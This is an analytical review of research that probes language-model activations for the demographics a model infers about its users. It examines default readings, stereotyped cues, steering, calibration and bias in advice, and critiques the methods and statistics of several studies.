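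A "no information" class can become a default. OLMo's gender probe seems to fall back on it after a few rounds, at least for women, whether or not the user has disclosed anything. A stable "no information" reading on neutral conversations is therefore poor evidence that the probe can identify them as neutral. Checking for this requires equally long conversations that contain a clear cue, where the right answer is known to be a group rather than "no information".

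A more basic limit is that "no information" describes the text, and a model can assume something about a user even when the messages contain no evidence for it. For example, a probe for gender may correctly classify a question about train times as "no information", but this doesn't show whether the model would guess that the user is a man.

### Surprisal gives different defaults

Surprisal allows no abstention, because one of the named groups always comes out on top. After six neutral rounds, these were the groups that most often had the lowest surprisal:

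| Attribute | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Unclear because of ties | Teenager 94% | Adult 68% |
| Gender | Female 76% | Female 100% | Male 85% |
| Race | Black 98% | White nearly 100% | Black 94% |
| Socioeconomic status | Low 92% | Low 100% | High 69% |

(Gemma's figures for the four age groups add up to 275%, so several groups must often have tied for the lowest surprisal.)

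The 100% for "female" on Llama could reflect only slight preferences, because a narrow lead counts the same as a wide one. The result also depends on word choice. The researchers took the lowest value among equivalent terms such as "teenager" and "adolescent", so a group with more synonyms has more chances to be selected. Reporting the probabilities would have let readers distinguish a slight lean from a collapse.

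Even so, the disagreements with the probes are informative. On the same 250 conversations, Gemma's probe predicted "male" more often than "female", while its surprisal favoured "female" in about three quarters of the conversations. For age on Llama, the probe favoured "child", surprisal favoured "teenager", and the model's answers to indirect questions mentioned adults most often. At most one of these age groups can be the model's real default, if it has one.

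Answers to indirect questions have their own distortions. After neutral conversations, 31% of OLMo's answers to the race questions mentioned only Black people, which could look like a default assumption that the user is Black. But when users had said they were White, 27% still did. Neplenbroek and colleagues noticed that OLMo often brought up health risks and books associated with Black people regardless of what the user had said. The questions asked about those subjects, so the answers may reflect what OLMo associates with the words "racial group" more than what it assumes about the user.

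Asking directly, as in "What is my race?", was the least sensitive method. Without a stated identity, the models almost never named a group, even after six stereotyped topics. A model may still have an estimate when it doesn't name a group. After six neutral rounds, Gemma never correctly named the socioeconomic status that users had stated, while the probe was still right 99.8% of the time. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found a similar gap. Models inconsistently reported their impressions of prompts when asked, but linear probes could decode those impressions more consistently. A consistent reading can still be wrong, as the "child" reading shows.

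### How far stereotyped topics move the reading

Replacing the six neutral topics with stereotyped ones changed some readings. When the user talked about things associated with Asian people, the share of "Asian" answers rose from 7.4% to 98.8% on Gemma and from 0% to 24.6% on Llama, but stayed at 0% on OLMo.

| Topics associated with | Gemma's probe: neutral → stereotyped | Llama's probe | OLMo's probe |
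|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 7% → 99% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic people | 0% → 89% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 5% |
| White people | 8% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Women | 36% → 93% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Men | 61% → 72% | 0% → 11% | 2% → 11% |
| Older adults | 0% → 21% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 2% |

The last row shows how strong the "child" default is. Six rounds about older people's interests moved Gemma's probe to "older adult" only about a fifth of the time.

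OLMo's 0% readings again seem to come partly from the probe. With topics associated with women, its "female" reading stayed at 0%, but the share of conversations in which "female" had the lowest surprisal rose from 16% to 74%.

Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a model should ideally keep a more neutral representation of a user who hasn't stated their identity, even when the topics fit a stereotype. That is a reasonable standard for how to treat people, but a large shift in the representation could still be correct as a matter of calibration. Suppose 10% of users are Asian and each topic is twice as likely to come from an Asian user as from anyone else. If the topics were independent, six of them would multiply the odds by 2⁶ = 64, from 1 to 9 to about 7 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

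In practice the evidence would be weaker, because the topics are related. Someone who likes miso soup is more likely to enjoy other Japanese food, whatever their background, so the second topic adds less evidence than the first. Real users also seldom raise six topics in a row from the same group's list. Without data on who talks about these topics, nobody can say whether Gemma's 99% or Llama's 25% is closer to the truth.

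The probes may also be reacting to the topics alone, but Llama's answers suggest that it sometimes infers something about the user. After a conversation with Asian topics, it was asked for a story about the user attending a festival from "my culture" and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Overall, the share of its answers to the race questions that mentioned only Asian people rose from 2% to 26%, close to the probe's 25%. On Gemma, the same share rose only from 0% to 0.2%, although the probe's figure was 99%.

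Other cues for the same groups might have given different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for one group change a model's behaviour in different ways, and that the conclusions they support only partly agree. The figures for "Asian" topics therefore describe only the foods, drinks, hobbies and traits on this list.

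### When topics clash with a stated identity

A calibrated reader should barely react to stereotyped topics once the user has stated their group, because very few people misstate their own gender or race to a chatbot. Men who like clothing design exist, and "I am a man" settles the matter. The probes were often swayed anyway. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of answers for the stated group and the second is the share for the group associated with the topics:

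| Stated identity and topics | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, men's topics | 69% / 29% | 55% / 39% | 2% / 6% |
| Man, women's topics | 56% / 41% | 61% / 29% | 42% / 0% |
| White, Asian topics | 32% / 68% | 43% / 54% | 83% / 0% |
| Black, Hispanic topics | 24% / 74% | 99% / 1% | 68% / 9% |
| Older adult, teenagers' topics | 90% / 7% | 100% / 0% | 77% / 0% |

Gemma's probe often predicted the race stereotypically associated with the topics instead of the one the user had stated. Llama's probe did this much less often, and not all of its mistakes for White users came from the stereotypes, since it classified 25% of self-declared White users as Asian even after neutral topics.

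The models' answers changed less than the probes' readings. When men talked to Gemma about topics associated with women, 41% of the probe's readings were "female", but only 8.6% of Gemma's answers to the gender questions mentioned only women, up from 0.6%. The share that mentioned only men fell from 56% to 46%. The topics did affect how Gemma treated these users, but using the probe's readings to measure how often Gemma got their gender wrong would exaggerate the effect.

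### Steering towards a group and towards "unknown"

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the readings by steering, adding the probe's weights for the desired class at ten of the later layers. They used a strength of 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundred times smaller.

Steering towards the stated identity worked well. In 85 of the 90 combinations of stated identity and clashing topics across the three models, the stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations. Steering also changed answers to indirect questions. For White users who had discussed Hispanic topics with OLMo, the share of answers that mentioned only White people rose from 12% to 91%.

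Steering may succeed partly because it makes certain words more likely. "A son" was one of the nine phrases that introduced men in the probe's training data. As the researchers steered Gemma more strongly towards "male", a story about the user's hobby eventually broke down into repetitions about a "son". At moderate strengths the story stayed fluent and its hero was a man, so the direction did change the content. But surprisal is a lenient test of the direction, because it measures the probability of words like those in the training introductions.

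Steering towards "no information" mostly failed. The aim was to stop stereotyped topics from affecting the answers to users who had not stated a group:

| Model and topics | Answers that mention only the stereotyped group: before → after steering |
|---|---|
| Gemma, women's topics | 40% → 35% |
| Gemma, men's topics | 35% → 28% |
| Llama, Asian topics | 26% → 32% |
| Llama, Hispanic topics | 34% → 42% |
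| OLMo, topics associated with Black people | 33% → 44% |

Gemma's answers about gender improved a little, but the others became more stereotyped.

A simple example shows why the same method could succeed for one goal and fail for the other. Suppose that a single number x in the activations places a user on a line from female (negative) to male (positive), and that a linear probe calculates three scores and chooses the highest:

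- male: x − 1
- female: −x − 1
- no information: 0

The probe correctly outputs "no information" when x is between −1 and 1. Its weight on x is 1 for "male", −1 for "female" and 0 for "no information". Adding enough of the "male" weight raises x until the probe classifies any user as male, and adding more doesn't change that classification. Adding the "no information" weight has no effect because it is 0, so it can't be used to steer toward "no information", even though the probe can detect that class.

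In this picture, "unknown" is a region between male and female. Reaching it means moving towards female from the male side but towards male from the female side, so no single vector works for both.

The real "no information" weights were not 0, since 42 greetings differ from hundreds of self-descriptions in many ways unrelated to gender or race. Adding those weights presumably made the activations more like those for a bare greeting while leaving the evidence from the topics in place. On OLMo, it also changed which group was favoured. Surprisal moved towards "adult", "Black" and "high" socioeconomic status, which it also favoured after neutral conversations. For gender, it moved towards "female", although it had favoured "male" after neutral conversations. So even where the steering seems to restore a default, that default is one of the named groups rather than a state of uncertainty.

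The training data may have caused the failure. A class built from hundreds of varied neutral conversations might have produced better weights, so a usable "unknown" direction may still be possible.

Removing a direction is the more natural way to undo a cue. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations that differed only in whether they contained demographic cues and ended with a request for five films. The average difference in activations gave them a direction v for each attribute, scaled to length 1, and they edited the activations as follows:

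h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Here v·h measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and α = 1 removes that component exactly. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this edit scales with the strength of the cue and opposes it whether v·h is positive or negative.

In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction in conversations with cues to both race and age lowered the share of films associated with the user's race by about 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But this result used α = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times its original size instead of setting it to zero. The method was also unreliable across models. The largest drop on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in the earlier study, was 3 points, and the targeted content fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings.

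Neutral conversations can lie anywhere along v, so setting the component along v to zero may place the user on one group's side rather than make the user's group unknown. An edit meant to make the group unknown would set the component to its average value in neutral conversations. If the model has a default group, that edit would restore the default along with the uncertainty.

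## Names, occupations and population statistics

Probe readings based on a first name or a job are easier to check than default readings. Official statistics record how many Connors are men and how many carpenters are women, but nobody knows who sends neutral messages. In December 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave chat models a single name or job as a cue and compared the probes' readings with the official statistics. Such cues are much weaker than the six rounds of stereotyped topics that Neplenbroek and colleagues used.

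The four models were Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. OLMo2-1B is by far the smallest, but its developers have published its training text.

### The prompts and their labels

The 2,500 training prompts equally covered every combination of gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). In a typical prompt, the user writes "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor" and then greets the chatbot. The researchers translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages so that the probes would not depend on English wording.

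Averaged over the three attributes, the probes' AUC was 0.999 for Qwen, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo. These scores are unsurprising for users who state their attributes outright. The probes also worked when users only implied their gender, for example by writing "as a father", and their readings persisted with little loss for at least five more turns.

The dataset also contained 500 prompts that disclosed nothing about the user. Some were factual questions from Natural Questions, a Google dataset, and others were tasks from a collection of basic Python problems. Such prompts could reveal a default, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not report how they labelled them or what the probes returned on them.

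The labels matter because a two-way logistic regression needs one for every training text. If the researchers labelled the 500 prompts "not female", the gender probe would have learned to classify neutral questions as almost certainly male. If they labelled the prompts male or female at random, it would have learned to assign each gender a probability of about 50%. The probe's readings on neutral questions could be evidence about the models only if the researchers left these prompts out of the training.

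### Other people in the message

The other people in the disclosure prompts, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, keep the probes from relying on words like "rich", but they may teach a different shortcut. These people always differ from the user, and there are only two classes, so a rich neighbour in the training prompts indicates a poor user. A probe that learned this would confidently classify the user as poor when a message mentions a rich neighbour and says nothing about the user.

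One of the published validation prompts works against this shortcut. A single father who barely makes rent describes a poor woman who paid his son's lunch debt, so both are poor. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't report a separate score for cases where both people share an attribute. Messages that describe only the other person would be a more direct test.

GPT-OSS sometimes mixes people up in its answers. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked five models to choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic told the customer that ___ had finished the repair", where the pronoun refers to the mechanic. When given only the sentence, GPT-OSS showed little overall preference. When an earlier sentence referred to the customer as "her" or "his", GPT-OSS strongly tended to choose the matching pronoun for the mechanic.

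The choices of four of the five models correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is, but most of these correlations disappeared when the earlier sentence was included. This test concerned people in a story rather than the user, so it doesn't contradict the probes' success with explicit statements. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's job prompts appear to describe the user alone. Their probes' readings might follow workforce statistics less closely for a user who writes "I'm a mechanic, and my customer wants her car back".

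### Readings from one name or one job

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common surnames for each race from US Census records. They wrote 25 prompts for each name. Magistral's probes predicted gender from first names with an AUC of 0.989 and race from surnames with an AUC of 0.984.

A common first name indicates a person's gender almost with certainty, so these names can't show whether the probes handle intermediate cases correctly. For surnames, the correct reading also depends heavily on the population's racial makeup. Suppose a surname is four times as common among Black people as among White people. The calibrated reading is 80% Black if the population has equal numbers of each, as in the training prompts, but only 40% if it has six White people for every Black person.

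An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, derived a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", then measured where 470 first names, including ambiguous ones, fell along it. In all four models they tested, a name's position correlated strongly with the percentage of Americans with that name who are women. However, they first sorted the names into ten groups covering unequal ranges of this percentage and treated the groups as evenly spaced. Names that are 2–5% female, for example, counted as 10–20% female. The correlation therefore reflects the order of the names more than the exact percentages.

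An and colleagues also found that mentioning a job changed the models' gender estimates most for ambiguous names. A calibrated reader's estimates would also change most for those names. If women are nine times as likely as men to hold a given job, mentioning it should raise a 50% probability of "female" to 90%, but a 99% probability only to 99.9%.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested 50 occupations, again with 25 prompts each. They compared the readings with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated:

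| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The wage comparison can test only whether the class readings rank occupations in the same order as wages do. It can't test the percentages themselves, because wages don't give the share of people in a job who are rich, and that share has no correct value without a definition of "rich".

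The third comparison used a 2019 survey by Kozlowski and colleagues, in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, including foods, sports and vehicles, by gender, race and class. Among pairs of items that people rated significantly differently, GPT-OSS's readings matched the human order for 80% of pairs on gender and race, and 68% on class. Guessing would match 50% on each.

The averages combine models that performed very differently. On class, GPT-OSS ordered only 51% of the clothing pairs and 53% of the music pairs as people did, while Magistral ordered 83% and 84%. The survey measured what people associate with each group, not who actually drinks beer or plays golf. These results may not extend to other kinds of cue, since *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that cues for the same group can have different effects.

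### Correct order, wrong level

A probe can rank occupations perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose three jobs employ 100 people each, and a probe gives these probabilities that a worker is a woman:

| Job | Share of women | Reading | Reading after subtracting 2.94 from the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| B | 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The rank correlation is 1. The AUC for telling the women from the men is 0.81, the same as for the correct readings of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90. But the Brier score is 0.40, compared with 0.17 for the correct readings. A probe that gave everyone the overall share of women, 53%, regardless of job would do better, at 0.25.

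The last column shows that most of the error comes from a lean towards "female" common to all three jobs. Removing this lean lowers the Brier score to about 0.17. A biased default could produce such a lean without changing the rank correlation or the AUC.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's plots of the share of women in each job against the probe's gender reading also show level, which these scores don't measure. They fit an isotonic regression to each plot, the best-fitting curve that never goes down. In the example above, this curve would pass through all three points, so a close fit is further evidence only that the order is correct. The accuracy of the level depends on how close the curve is to the diagonal that a calibrated probe would follow. The paper doesn't report this distance or any other measure of calibration.

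The same curve could help interpret a default. If a neutral question got a reading of 0.90 in the example, the curve would translate it to 20%, meaning that the reading is typical of people in a job that is 20% female. This comparison doesn't depend on the probe's intercept, which affects jobs and neutral questions equally. For the same reason, it wouldn't detect any assumption that the model applies equally to every user.

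### Exaggeration in the models' own output

More is known about gender shares in the text that models write. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of the workers invented by DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% of GPT-4's and 89% of Gemini's.

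The models generally exaggerated real gender differences between occupations, overstating the majority gender's share of each job. There were exceptions, such as chefs, who are 23% women in the BLS figures, but all four models made most of them women. The models also ranked occupations by salary fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.80, but gave salaries that were far too high for prestigious jobs such as chief executive.

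A model that invents one worker at a time may choose the most typical one, so these results don't prove that it estimates nearly all engineers to be men. *SPAGBias* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the probabilities that models give to each gender in different places. In a Chicago survey, 72% of women and 52% of men had used a professional salon, so men would be 42% of those customers if there were equal numbers of men and women. Six models correctly rated men as less likely customers than women, but the average probability they gave men, 0.6%, was far too low.

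*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured calibration for pronouns in sentences about workers. Gemma-2-9B's expected calibration error on one dataset was 7% for sentences with male pronouns and 93% for those with female pronouns. The paper concludes that the model is well calibrated for men and poorly for women.

Those two figures add up to 100%, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the model may give "he" a 93% probability in every sentence. It would then be right on all the male sentences, with confidence 7 points too low, and wrong on all the female ones, with confidence 93 points too high. Calibration also has to be measured on both genders together, because separate errors can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If 60% of the people are men and the text gives no evidence of gender, a calibrated prediction is 60% male, yet its error would be 40 points on the men and 60 points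 on the women.

### Frequencies in the training text

The order of the readings may come from how often the training text describes men and women in each role. To test this with OLMo, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched a sample of 10 billion tokens from its training text for occupations and sports, took about a thousand passages for each, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing the job or sport. The share of women in these passages correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.80 for occupations and 0.78 for sports.

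These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope or height. They would be just as high if every reading were 30 points too male. They also don't prove that the passages caused the readings, since both could reflect other features of the same text.

If a model copied the gender proportions of its training text, its readings would probably be more male than the workforce. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, counted gendered words near 220 occupations in Dolma, the training text of the earlier model OLMo 7B. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The base model, which had no chat training, followed these proportions closely, with women slightly rarer than in the text.

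Chat training changed the overall representation of women across occupations in OLMo 7B. The final chat version over-represented women in most occupations, although traditionally male jobs remained the least female. Two models can therefore rank jobs in the same order by share of women but differ greatly in the shares themselves.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed this change through each stage of training in the newer OLMo 3. They asked the model for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating a gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage of chat training, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. Multiplying the odds by 3.1 would raise a 20% share of women to 44% and a 50% share to 76%.

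Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. The later versions all used the same prompt, but the differences between them are too small to be certain. Occupation still mattered far more than training stage. The odds that a secretary was a woman were over 1,000 times those for a carpenter.

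Word counts don't explain the shift. In the text used for the first stage of chat training, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Counting mentions of men and women in a model's training text may therefore predict which jobs it treats as more female, but not the gender it assumes by default after chat training.

### Steering and career advice

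Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the directions their probes found affect the models' answers. They asked the models to guess whether the user's first name was Luna or Max, whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. As they steered more strongly along the gender, race or class direction, the answers moved from one option to the other.

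These questions ask a model to guess about the user, so they show that the directions affect its answers about that person, but not how much the same estimate affects ordinary advice. In a related test, An and colleagues had models predict people's occupations from biographies with different first names inserted. They found only a partial link between an internal measure based on the gender direction and the bias in the predictions. Across 28 occupations, the two correlated at 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. The measure missed the bias for some jobs, including nurses, and wrongly indicated one for others, including accountants.

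Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave GPT-OSS a user's first name as a stored "memory", as commercial chatbots do, then asked it to recommend sports. It suggested dance and zumba twice as often to users with female names as to those with male names, and powerlifting and taekwondo more than twice as often to users with male names. The test used only ten names, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect on the results.

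They then asked GPT-OSS and GPT-5 to choose between two jobs for the user, one typically associated with men and one with women, using 200 pairs of jobs with five answers for each. When the user stated a gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?", GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. When the memory instead mentioned a sport that the probes associated with one gender, GPT-5 answered. With male-associated sports, it recommended the typically male job 82.7% of the time.

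The paper is inconsistent about the result for female-associated sports, which was 62.5%. The main text describes this as the share of typically male jobs, while the caption of the chart describes it as the share of jobs that match the stereotype, which would make it typically female jobs. The difference is large:

| Meaning of the 62.5% | Typically male job, male-associated sport | Typically male job, female-associated sport | Gap |
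|---|---|---|---|
| Typically male jobs (main text) | 82.7% | 62.5% | 20 points |
| Jobs matching the stereotype (caption) | 82.7% | 37.5% | 45 points |

The caption is more plausible, because the paper presents GPT-OSS's figures for users who stated their gender, 68.1% for men and 61.8% for women, as evidence of stereotyping. If both figures were shares of typically male jobs, men and women would differ by only about 6 points, which could be chance.

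On either version, the sport changed GPT-5's advice, and refusing to answer when a gender is stated did not prevent this. It is less clear whether the advice changed because GPT-5 inferred the user's gender. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's activations, and a sport might suggest a job directly, for instance if the model associates boxers with physical work.

The experiment also has no condition that leaves out both the user's gender and any sport. GPT-5's choices in that condition would show which kind of job it recommends by default. If they were close to its choices for users with male-associated sports, that would suggest a male default, though a general preference for those jobs could produce the same result.

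## Neutral messages that read as male

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not publish their probes' readings on neutral prompts. *What gives you away*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, replicated the TalkTuner probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and found that a neutral question read as 94% male.

Most of the study examines which features of a message change the probes' readings. The author took 48 neutral messages on everyday subjects such as travel, cooking, money and tech support and, with help from the chatbot Claude, changed one feature at a time, for instance by adding an emoji or a typo. This produced 520 pairs of messages covering ten kinds of edit. For each pair, the author measured how far the edit moved the probes' logits for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood.

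### Equal shifts from a male starting point

A user who writes "as a dad of three" reads as 99.6% male, but one who writes "as a mum of three" reads as about 50% male. A commenter suspected a mistake in the method. The author replied that the two phrases move the reading equally far in opposite directions, which is clear from the logits:

| Message | Reading (male) | Logit | Change from the neutral question | Reading if the neutral question were at 50% |
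|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 | – | 0.50 |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.19 | 0.55 |
| "My husband and I" | 0.97 | 3.48 | +0.72 | 0.67 |
| "Dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.52 | +2.77 | 0.94 |
| "Mum of three" | about 0.50 | 0 | −2.75 | 0.06 |

If the training classes were balanced, as the author says they were, the prior odds are 1. A reading of 94% then means the probe rates the neutral question as about 16 times as likely to come from a man as from a woman (0.94 / 0.06). "Dad of three" multiplies the odds by 16 again, so the ordinary question shifts the probe's output toward male as much as a user's mention of being a father does.

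Moving the starting point to 50% would not fix the probe, as the last column shows. The probe would still give a "mum of three" a 6% chance of being a man, which is far too high, so it also responds too weakly to plain statements of gender. It would give someone who writes "my husband and I" a 67% chance of being a man, although most people who write that are presumably women.

The husband result surprised another commenter, and the author first doubted that the order would hold up because each figure came from a single phrase. Further tests confirmed that the probe consistently scored "my husband and I" as more male than "my wife and I", by around 0.56 logits, although it scored "I have a husband" as female. Mentioning a brother, a sister or a named person also shifted the user's score towards that person's gender. The probe apparently responds partly to gendered words, regardless of whom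 they describe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried to prevent this mistake by including other people in their training prompts.

### Emojis, prices and grammar

Of the ten kinds of edit, adding an emoji had the clearest effect on inferred gender, with a z-score of 23.4. The scores were 14.2 for explicit statements about the user, 11.8 for emotional framing, 8.9 for slang and 7.0 for changes such as typos and missing capitals.

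A z-score measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, not how large it is. An emoji moved the gender reading by an average of 0.62 logits, compared with 0.035 for random edits. "Dad of three" and "mum of three" each moved it more than four times as far as an emoji did.

A shift of 0.62 logits towards "female" would be calibrated if women used these emojis about 1.9 times as often as men, which is plausible. It would lower a reading of 94% male only to 89%. Yet a single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, so those messages must have started closer to 50% or shifted much more than average.

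All of these changes went from male to female. This is weak evidence about emojis, because if nearly all the messages start out labelled "male", hardly any could change the other way.

Moving the emoji from the end to the middle of the message kept 89% of the effect, so the probe was not just reacting to an unusual token near where it reads activations. *It's How You Ask* found a similar sensitivity to style. Typically feminine or masculine wording changed a model's outputs, but signing a message with a woman's or a man's name did not.

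Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted class in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget words such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. The author suggests that the model's training may have treated luxury and budget language differently. The gap could also arise if the probe labels most neutral messages "lower class" by default, since "cheapest" can't lower that label but "five-star" can raise it. Comparing the average shifts in logits would show whether luxury words have a stronger effect.

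More complex grammar raised the predicted education level. Writing in lowercase or without punctuation lowered it in 7% of pairs, and typos lowered it in 8%, with one exception. Expanding contractions or switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect on any attribute.

The author also used activation patching to trace where the information travels in the model. This involves running both messages of a pair and copying activations from one run into the other at the tokens the messages share. If copying them at a given layer removes most of the difference between the readings, information about the edit has already spread beyond the edited words. For the pairs with the largest effects, this typically happened around layer 16 for emojis and explicit statements, and around layer 6 for contractions. Information about an emoji therefore reaches other positions before the probe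 reads it at the last token. This method can't locate a default, because a default is present in both messages of a pair.

One example links the gender reading to the model's reply. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe read the message as 88% male. Adding an emoji changed the reading to 90% female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back towards "male" while keeping the emoji removed that emphasis.

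This example is extreme because the emoji moved the reading by 4.2 logits, nearly seven times the average. The steering also overshot, taking the reading to 99.8% male instead of back to 88%. A strong push towards "male" changed this reply, but restoring the original estimate might not have been enough. The author warns against generalising from this example.

### How typical the 94% reading is

The 94% figure comes from one neutral question, and the probe's reading for the turbulence question was 88% male. In a later reply to a comment, the author said that the probe leaned 85% male after further experiments. If that is an average reading, the usual default is weaker than the 94% figure, with odds of roughly 6 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. If it is the share of messages labelled "male", then about one neutral message in seven read as female without any edit.

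Swapping one neutral phrase for another can reverse a model's default gender. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two image generators on prompts that mentioned no gender. More than 90% of the people that GPT Image 1.5 drew for "a human being" or "an individual" looked male, but 72.5% of those it drew for "someone" looked female. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women for all the prompts. Image generators are different from probes, but this result is a good reason to report the mean and spread for all 48 messages.

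*What gives you away* repeated the edits on three larger models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, training new probes for each. Across the 50 combinations of edit and attribute, the rank correlations with the original results were 0.91, 0.88 and 0.92. All 31 effects it compared had the same direction in all three models as in the original results.

This is good evidence that models are similarly sensitive to edits, but it doesn't test the male default. Each effect is a difference between two readings, so any constant lean toward male or female cancels out. One model could start at 94% male and another at 94% female, and their effects could still match. The post gives no neutral readings for the larger models.

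Neplenbroek and colleagues' gender probes on the same three models leaned male only for Gemma. But those probes had a "no information" option, so a two-way probe on Llama or OLMo could still default strongly to male.

### Does the model assume a man?

One commenter objected that the male default might come from the probe rather than the model, because the probe's intercept is fitted to its training data. The readings would then show which way an edit shifts the result, but not the true level. The author answered that the original probes were trained on equal numbers of men and women and were 94% accurate, so they shouldn't lean male. But both facts concern conversations that mostly contain gender cues, so the probes could still lean male on neutral text.

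The author's other reply is stronger. When asked whether the user was male or female after one neutral message, Llama answered "male" 78% of the time. This test doesn't depend on a probe, so it is the best evidence in the study that the model itself leans towards assuming users are male. But it doesn't measure how confident the model is. A model that gave "male" a probability of 55% and always chose the more likely answer would answer "male" every time. Llama may also tend to pick whichever option comes first in the question, which the author could check by reversing the order.

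Other language models also default to masculine forms in their output, without a probe. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) had models translate sentences that gave no clue to a worker's gender. Llama 2 and a related translation model, TowerBase, chose a masculine form about 85% of the time. When the sentence did contain a cue, Llama 2 chose the correct form for 81% of the men but only 23% of the women. TowerInstruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, had a much weaker masculine default and chose the correct form for 52% of the women.

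The models may have used masculine forms in these translations only because that is the convention for someone of unknown gender, a usage *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) calls masculine generics. The translations therefore don't prove that the models assumed the workers were men. They also concern people described in a sentence, not the person typing.

In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, Llama's close relative Llama-3.1-8B always gave "female" or an equivalent term a higher probability than the terms for the other genders. This is evidence against the idea that chat models in general assume an unknown user is a man.

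Asking a model to guess a user's gender can also change its answer. A commenter sometimes asks Claude to guess their demographics in conversations about research and software, and it usually puts their gender at 50/50. The commenter wondered whether the question makes the model rely on concrete evidence and answer neutrally when there is none. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found a similar effect with pronouns. When prompts included instructions and mentioned gender, models used "they" more often and "he" less often. A model could therefore answer 50/50 when asked and still default to male in ordinary conversation.

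A better test would avoid asking altogether and compare the model's ordinary replies with steered ones, as suggested for TalkTuner.

### Unmarked men in the training conversations

The male default could also come from the role-played training conversations, if the chatbots wrote female users with gendered cues but often wrote male users without them. This would resemble masculine generics, where the male form also serves as the neutral one.

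One could test this directly by marking which of the released conversations contain a gender cue and counting the men and women among the rest. To justify a 94% reading, about 160 of 170 conversations without a cue would have to come from men.

Researchers could also remove the conversations without cues, keep the number of men and women equal, and retrain the probe. If men whose conversations lack cues cause the male default, the probe's male readings on neutral messages should fall substantially.

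The quickest check is to run Garg's wording-only classifier on the 48 neutral messages. If it also scores them as about 94% male, the training conversations are enough to explain the default. If its scores average about 50%, the default more likely comes from the model's activations or from how the probe responds to them.

The exact percentage may be unreliable because short neutral messages differ from the classifier's training texts. A consistent lean toward male across all 48 messages would be more informative than the percentage for any one message.

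### An accident of the probe

A probe can also default to male when neither the model nor the training conversations are skewed toward male. The neutral messages are single turns, while the original probes were trained on longer conversations. If a message's length or format shifts the activations along the direction of the probe's weights, the probe's output will change even though the shift has nothing to do with gender. An intercept that suits the training conversations would then be wrong for short messages.

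To check this, the author could put the neutral questions at the end of neutral conversations that are as long as those in the training set. A large drop in the male reading would suggest that the format caused much of it. The added turns would have to vary, because Neplenbroek and colleagues' age probes drifted towards "child" over six rounds of similar neutral messages.

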